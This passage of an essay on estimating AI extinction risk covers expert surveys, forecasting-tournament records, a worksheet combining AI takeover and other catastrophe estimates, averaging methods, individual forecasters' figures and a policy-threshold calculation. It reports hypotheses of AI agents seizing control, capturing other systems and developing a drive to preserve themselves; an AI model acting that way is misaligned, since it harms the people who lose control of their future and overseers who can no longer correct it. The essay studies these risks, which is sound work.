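People who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety, and people who don't are more likely to build AI or ignore the issue. AI safety specialists may therefore be worried because they know more, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the link between knowledge and concern. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of whom replied, and analysed 111 responses. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. He asked them how well they knew some technical terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

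The answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a tool that people can control. Its members tend to believe that future AI won't have its own goals, that people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and that others exaggerate catastrophic risks. The other group sees advanced AI as an agent that people may not be able to control, and expects it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The two views overlap. In the full sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

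Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the safety terms were less likely to see AI as a tool. Scalable oversight, for example, means methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

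Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that the risks are overstated was only −0.23. Squaring it gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Even this 5% may not be an effect of knowledge, because someone already worried about AI has more reason to learn the words. Most of the safety researchers also came from a single fellowship programme. (Their average scores are all whole sevenths, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.)

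Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts to read, three with warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly, but he found no clear difference between the texts' effects.

A Harvard event in March 2026 had a clearer effect. Soares gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physicist who raised counterarguments. Audience members answered the same questions immediately before and after. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose by about six points to 56.9%, and the median moved up a band, to 60–80%.

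Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, which is too few to show a trend. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject gave much the same estimates as everyone else, so the link Field found between familiarity and concern did not appear in this audience, who had all chosen to attend such a talk.

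The increase after the talk is weak evidence that ignorance causes scepticism. The audience heard mostly one side, and some may have felt expected to give a higher answer the second time. Nobody checked whether the change lasted, and in Hackenburg's experiments, the effects of persuasion on British policy views had mostly faded within months. Still, many newcomers raised their estimates after an hour, whereas the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who had already heard and rejected the arguments during the tournament, hardly changed theirs in eight weeks. Unfamiliarity may explain a fair amount of disagreement among the public and ordinary AI researchers, but it explains very little among the people who have studied the question most.

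### Whose record is better

If the arguments don't resolve the disagreement, a forecaster might give more weight to the group with the better track record. The 2022 tournament provides a partial test of which group that is.

Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall on the first 38 questions to resolve, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they made different mistakes. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems later achieved, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

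Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Assuming that the world changes slowly therefore brought the superforecasters closer than the experts on hydrogen, though it made them less accurate on AI. It is reasonable to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress, but these results don't show that their expectations of rapid change are more accurate in general.

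The Olympiad result has only a small effect on an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose a reader began by trusting both groups equally, and averaged the experts' median of 3% and the other group's 0.38% to get 1.7%. The experts had given the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, about 3.7 times the other group's 2.3%. If she uses that one result to adjust her trust in each group on every question, the experts' share rises from 50% to 79% and her estimate of extinction risk rises to about 2.4%. Even that is probably too big a change, because the groups disagree mostly about what powerful AI would do, and a mathematics competition provides little evidence about that.

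The institute also found that participants' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of various risks by 2100. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Most of what we know about forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years, and nobody knows how much of that skill remains over 75 years.

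The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts' view of AI progress by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't.

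## Combining the estimates and using the total

Other people can check a total only if they can see the entries behind it and replace the ones they reject. This worksheet estimates the probability that all humans die by 2100 in a catastrophe to which AI contributes. Each possible future belongs to only one numbered line, so the lines can be added together. An asterisk marks an entry that is at least partly illustrative.

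| Line | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. AI takeover | 0.52% | 5.4% | 22% |
| 1b. Everyone dies, given a takeover | 12.5%* | 25% | 94%* |
| 1. Takeover that ends in extinction (1a × 1b) | 0.065% | 1.35% | 20.7% |
| 2. War between coalitions | 0.074% | 0.55% | 2%* |
| 3. Human misuse of pathogens | 0.01% | 0.1%* | 1% |
| 4. Loss of wisdom | 0.01%* | 0.2%* | 3.75%* |
| 5. Anything else | 0.01%* | 0.1%* | 1%* |
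| Total (lines 1 to 5) | 0.17% | 2.3% | 28% |

The takeover entries come from the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's first five premises, Carlsmith's own original answers, and Christiano. The 25% in line 1b is Greenblatt's. The 12.5% is half that, on the assumption that survivors are hard to reach, and the 94% is for an AI that is indifferent and thorough. The first two war entries are the tournament's median estimates of nuclear extinction from superforecasters and nuclear experts, and the third is the partly invented 0.29% per decade, extended to 2100. The low and high pathogen entries are also tournament medians. The 3.75% is Greenblatt's 25% multiplied by Christiano's 15% probability of a future that goes irreversibly wrong without takeover or mass death.

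Few of these figures fit their lines exactly. Carlsmith's figures run to 2070, and Christiano's takeover figure has no deadline. The nuclear medians include wars that don't involve AI and leave out other weapons. The estimates also were not made with this division in mind, so the total may count some futures twice. That matters little here, because treating the five lines as independent events that could happen together would lower the high total only from 28% to 27%.

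The low and high columns don't form a confidence interval. If errors in the entries were unrelated, they would very rarely all be too high or all be too low. But one person's estimates are often high on every entry or low on every entry, as Lifland's and Garfinkel's were on Carlsmith's premises, so some forecasters do end up near each end.

### Which entry matters most

To find out which entry moves the total most, a forecaster can start from the middle column and change one entry at a time.

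| Entry changed | Total with the low entry | Total with the high entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Everyone dies, given a takeover | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Loss of wisdom | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| War between coalitions | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Human misuse of pathogens | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Anything else | 2.2% | 3.2% |

The probability of takeover ranks first, but changing one entry at a time understates how much the takeover line matters. The two entries on that line are multiplied together, so raising both to their high values adds 19 percentage points, bringing the total to about 22%. Raising either one alone adds about 4 points.

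The ranking also depends on the ranges she entered. Critch gives 50% for a gradual loss of control that ends in extinction. The worksheet omits this figure because the estimate has no deadline. With 50% in line 4, the middle total would be 52%, and loss of wisdom would matter far more than anything else.

### Averaging several people's numbers

Suppose three people have filled in the worksheet and their totals are 1%, 5% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 56/3, or about 19%. The other common method is to average the odds geometrically. The three odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 1, so

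(1/99 × 5/95 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.081

Odds of 0.081 correspond to a probability of 0.081/1.081, or about 7.5%.

As with the survey answers, the arithmetic mean makes sense if the three people have competing views of the world that are equally likely to be right. The 50% estimate alone contributes almost 17 of the mean's 19 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds makes sense if all three have seen much the same evidence and each misjudges its strength. Using it means assuming that an error that multiplies the odds by ten is as likely as one that divides them by ten, so the errors tend to cancel.

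Taking the geometric mean of the odds ensures that the combined probabilities of extinction and survival add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities does not. The three probabilities of extinction have a geometric mean of 6.3%, and the three probabilities of survival (99%, 95% and 50%) have a geometric mean of 78%, which add up to only 84%.

Each method is sensitive to one kind of extreme answer. If the first person says 1 in 10 million instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 7.5% to 0.17%. If she says zero, the geometric mean becomes zero whatever the others think. A forecaster who uses the geometric mean has to decide whether a tiny number reflects real confidence or a dismissive mood.

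For estimates of extinction from AI, I lean towards the arithmetic mean, because the adversarial collaboration found that the two sides disagree about how the world works, not just about how to read shared evidence. But the mean gives the person at 50% the same weight as each of the other two, and someone who thinks she is less likely to be right should give her less.

### Giving each input a distribution

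A forecaster who isn't sure whether to write 5% or 20% can enter a range of values with a probability for each. A computer then picks a random value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive model that does this with Carlsmith's six premises. For each premise, the model fits a bell curve to the log odds of the estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers, so the width of the curve shows how much they disagreed. In one resulting graph, half of the simulated totals are below 1% and a tenth are above 15%.

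The modellers also started from Carlsmith's original 5% and gradually increased the uncertainty about every premise. The median total fell to about 0.75% while the mean hardly changed, so the lower median isn't reassuring, either here or in Bates's argument for optimism. The modellers point out that the effect reverses if six conditions must all hold for survival rather than for catastrophe. Added uncertainty then raises the median risk, and the mean again hardly changes.

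That result holds only if the inputs vary independently. In general, for two uncertain inputs x and y,

mean of (x × y) = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

Covariance is positive when high values of one input tend to go with high values of the other. In the worksheet, if the low, middle and high values of each entry are equally likely and the entries vary independently, the average total is 7.0%. If the entries instead move together, so that all are low, all are middle or all are high, the average total is 10.3%, the mean of the three column totals. The whole difference comes from the two takeover entries. Both averages are well above the middle column's 2.3% because the high entries are much further above the middle ones than the low entries are below them. The published model treats its six premises as independent, so it leaves out any effect of covariance.

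Users of the model can also include the outside view. They rate five broad considerations, such as how often past arguments for existential risk have held up, and choose how much weight to give them. If the premises give 5% and the outside view gives 1%, weighting the premises three to one gives 4%, and equal weights give 3%. Participants in a workshop on the model recommended equal weights.

### Grace's guide to guessing

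Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, gave a talk in 2023 to help people make their own guess. She advised them to make it before looking at anyone else's, or at least separately, because a community in which everyone defers to everyone else can end up confident for no good reason. People who have worked through the question themselves also find it easier to see what they could do about the risk.

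Her own guess shows that a forecaster needn't start from a chain of premises. She asked how much of the world's thinking would soon be working towards bad futures and how much towards good ones. AI will add an enormous amount of thinking, and the danger is that much of it serves AI agents with bad goals. Her inputs, which she freely said she had made up, were roughly these:

- 28% of AI systems are agents, meaning systems that pursue goals.
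- Agents can spend about half of their thinking on their own goals.
- Agents also gain control of about 20% of the thinking done by AI systems that are mere tools.
- About half of the agents' goals are bad.

About 14% of AI thinking then serves bad goals. Agents' own thinking contributes 7% (0.28 × 0.5 × 0.5), and captured tools contribute 7.2% (0.72 × 0.2 × 0.5).

This is a share, not yet a probability, so Grace gave the inputs distributions and found that more thinking went toward bad goals than good ones in 27% of simulated worlds. She lowered this to about 18% because agents with different bad goals would get in each other's way and humans would still own most other resources. Adding other scenarios brought her to 19% that morning, though she warned that she might change it the next day. She was mainly estimating whether AI takes control of the future, so her 19% is comparable to Christiano's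 22% rather than to an extinction estimate.

### How one forecaster went from 3% to 17%

Grace left it to her listeners to combine their own guesses with other people's. Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, did this publicly twice, and his two results differed by a factor of five.

In June 2025, Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, worked through eleven claims that the podcast host Liron Shapira calls the Doom Train. Each is a reason to expect no catastrophe, and Robins gave most of them a probability. He thought there was a 15% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2040, for example, and a 1% chance that a misaligned superintelligence would spare us. Together they gave him an "inside view", an estimate from the details of the case, of 30.63%. He then multiplied it by three discounts:

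- 0.75, because earlier predictions of doom have failed
- 0.2, because superforecasters give very low estimates
- 0.6, because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem alarmed

The result was 0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 2.76%.

Robins later cited his 2025 figure as 3.38%, which is confusing but correct. Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a transcript of a debate between the two, shows that Robins updated and retitled the post on 23 June. After reading an Anthropic study of misaligned behaviour, he had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will be aligned by default from 40% to 15%. That raised his inside view to about 37.5%, and multiplying this by 0.09 gives 3.38%.

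The three discounts multiply to 0.09, which determined most of the answer. One commenter noticed that Robins couldn't have ended above 9% even if the eleven claims had made doom certain. Robins also applied the discounts incorrectly. He called them Bayes factors but multiplied the probability by them, when a Bayes factor multiplies odds. Odds of 0.375/0.625 = 0.6, multiplied by 0.09, give 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. His figure of 0.12% for superforecasters came from the adversarial collaboration, which had picked its sceptics for their low estimates.

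In the debate, Shapira argued that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence, because people would observe the same thing whether extinction was two years away or a million. Robins agreed that this wasn't a proper Bayes factor. He softened the discounts to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, which raised his estimate to 8%, though his gut feeling was still about 5%.

On 6 August 2026, Robins published a new figure in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). His inside view had risen only to 42.22%. AI had progressed quickly, and misbehaving models had weakened his hope that intelligence brings moral goodness, but the year's accidents led him to raise his probability that people would notice a misaligned system and stop it, from 20% to 30%.

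The bigger change was in the discounts. He dropped the one for failed prophecies, partly because most past prophets of doom weren't experts on the thing they feared. He also dropped the one for calm insiders, since many insiders were no longer calm. He kept the superforecasters but now averaged their estimate with his own, giving them 60% of the weight. Their latest median was 0.88% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050:

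0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Nearly all of the increase comes from how he combined his view with other people's, and very little comes from a year of news about AI. His new inside view would have given 3.8% with his old discounts, while his old inside view would have given 15.5% with his new method.

The new method is better, but the answer still depends on choices that he admits are largely arbitrary. Giving the superforecasters 80% of the weight would have produced 9.1%. Keeping their weight at 60% but averaging the odds geometrically would have produced 4.9%. He also combines estimates of different events. The superforecasters' figure includes disasters that most people survive. In 2025 he described doom as everybody dying, although one of the eleven claims is about whether people would live in peace after solving alignment.

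### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

One careful person can get 5% or 17% from the same beliefs, which raises the question of whether governments should use such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they should not. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. But a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people a justification, and they think no forecaster can supply one. They see three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right.

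Inductive estimates rely on past cases. Car insurers have plenty of similar drivers to count, so choosing a slightly different group changes their estimates by perhaps 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI has no comparable set of past cases.

Deductive estimates rely on a trusted model of how the event would happen. This can work even for extinction, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and end farming. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to loss of control. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but they can't learn from this what such an AI would do.

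That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guesses. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions can't establish trust in their estimates for rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, one of whom never reports less than 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. An evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in their scores under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which is based on squared errors.

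This is a strong argument against treating anyone's track record as evidence that they can distinguish 1% from 0.0001%. It is weaker when the gap is more percentage points, because results on ordinary questions would soon expose a forecaster who said 20% whenever she should have said 1%. Even so, skill on ordinary questions might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high, partly because of who chooses to work on AI. Scoring may also push estimates up, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out wrong. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to choose the upper end of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately don't examine why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI.

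### What a government can do without an agreed number

A government's policy on AI implies a view of the risk, even if the government refuses to name a probability. If it lets companies build increasingly powerful systems, it is acting as though the risk is small enough for the benefits to outweigh it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government must justify restricting people but not leaving them alone, but this is a claim about legitimate government and doesn't make the risk smaller. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented that people who distrust all the forecasts can't be confident in that prediction either.

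The two sides agree on more than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Robins told Shapira that he would support many of the same measures whether the risk was 1%, 5%, 15% or even 80%, including public money for safety research and stricter security at the leading AI companies. In the comment, the reader sensibly adds that such policies should also do enough good if the risk turns out to be high.

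A threshold can test whether a choice really holds across the range. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share r of the extinction risk, and extinction would mean a loss of L. The measure is worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above

p* = C / (r × L)

Take a programme of safety research and security that costs $400 billion and removes a tenth of the risk. Count only the 8 billion people now alive, at $1 million each, so that L is $8,000 trillion. All these values are illustrative. The threshold is then

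$0.4 trillion / (0.1 × $8,000 trillion) = 0.05%

All three worksheet totals are above this threshold, so forecasters at 0.17%, 2.3% and 28% should all support the programme, even if they still disagree about the probability. This agreement doesn't extend to forecasters who accept Freitas-Groff's geometric mean of 0.03%, which is just below the threshold, or Thorstad's 0.00002%, which is far below it.

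If the measure were a hundred times as expensive, as a long halt to AI development might be, the threshold would rise to 5%. The middle column's 2.3% would be too low to justify the halt, but the 7.0% from treating the same entries as uncertain would be high enough. A decision about trillions of dollars would depend on how someone chose to summarise a table of partly invented numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seems right to me here, and a government would need better reasons than a total like this to impose a halt.

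The share r deserves as much scrutiny as the probability. If the $400 billion programme removed only a thousandth of the risk, its threshold would also be 5%. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that anyone can estimate such effects, for the same reason that Christiano found it hard to say what "no effort" would mean. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make extinction more likely, a halt would have a negative r, and no probability of extinction would justify it.
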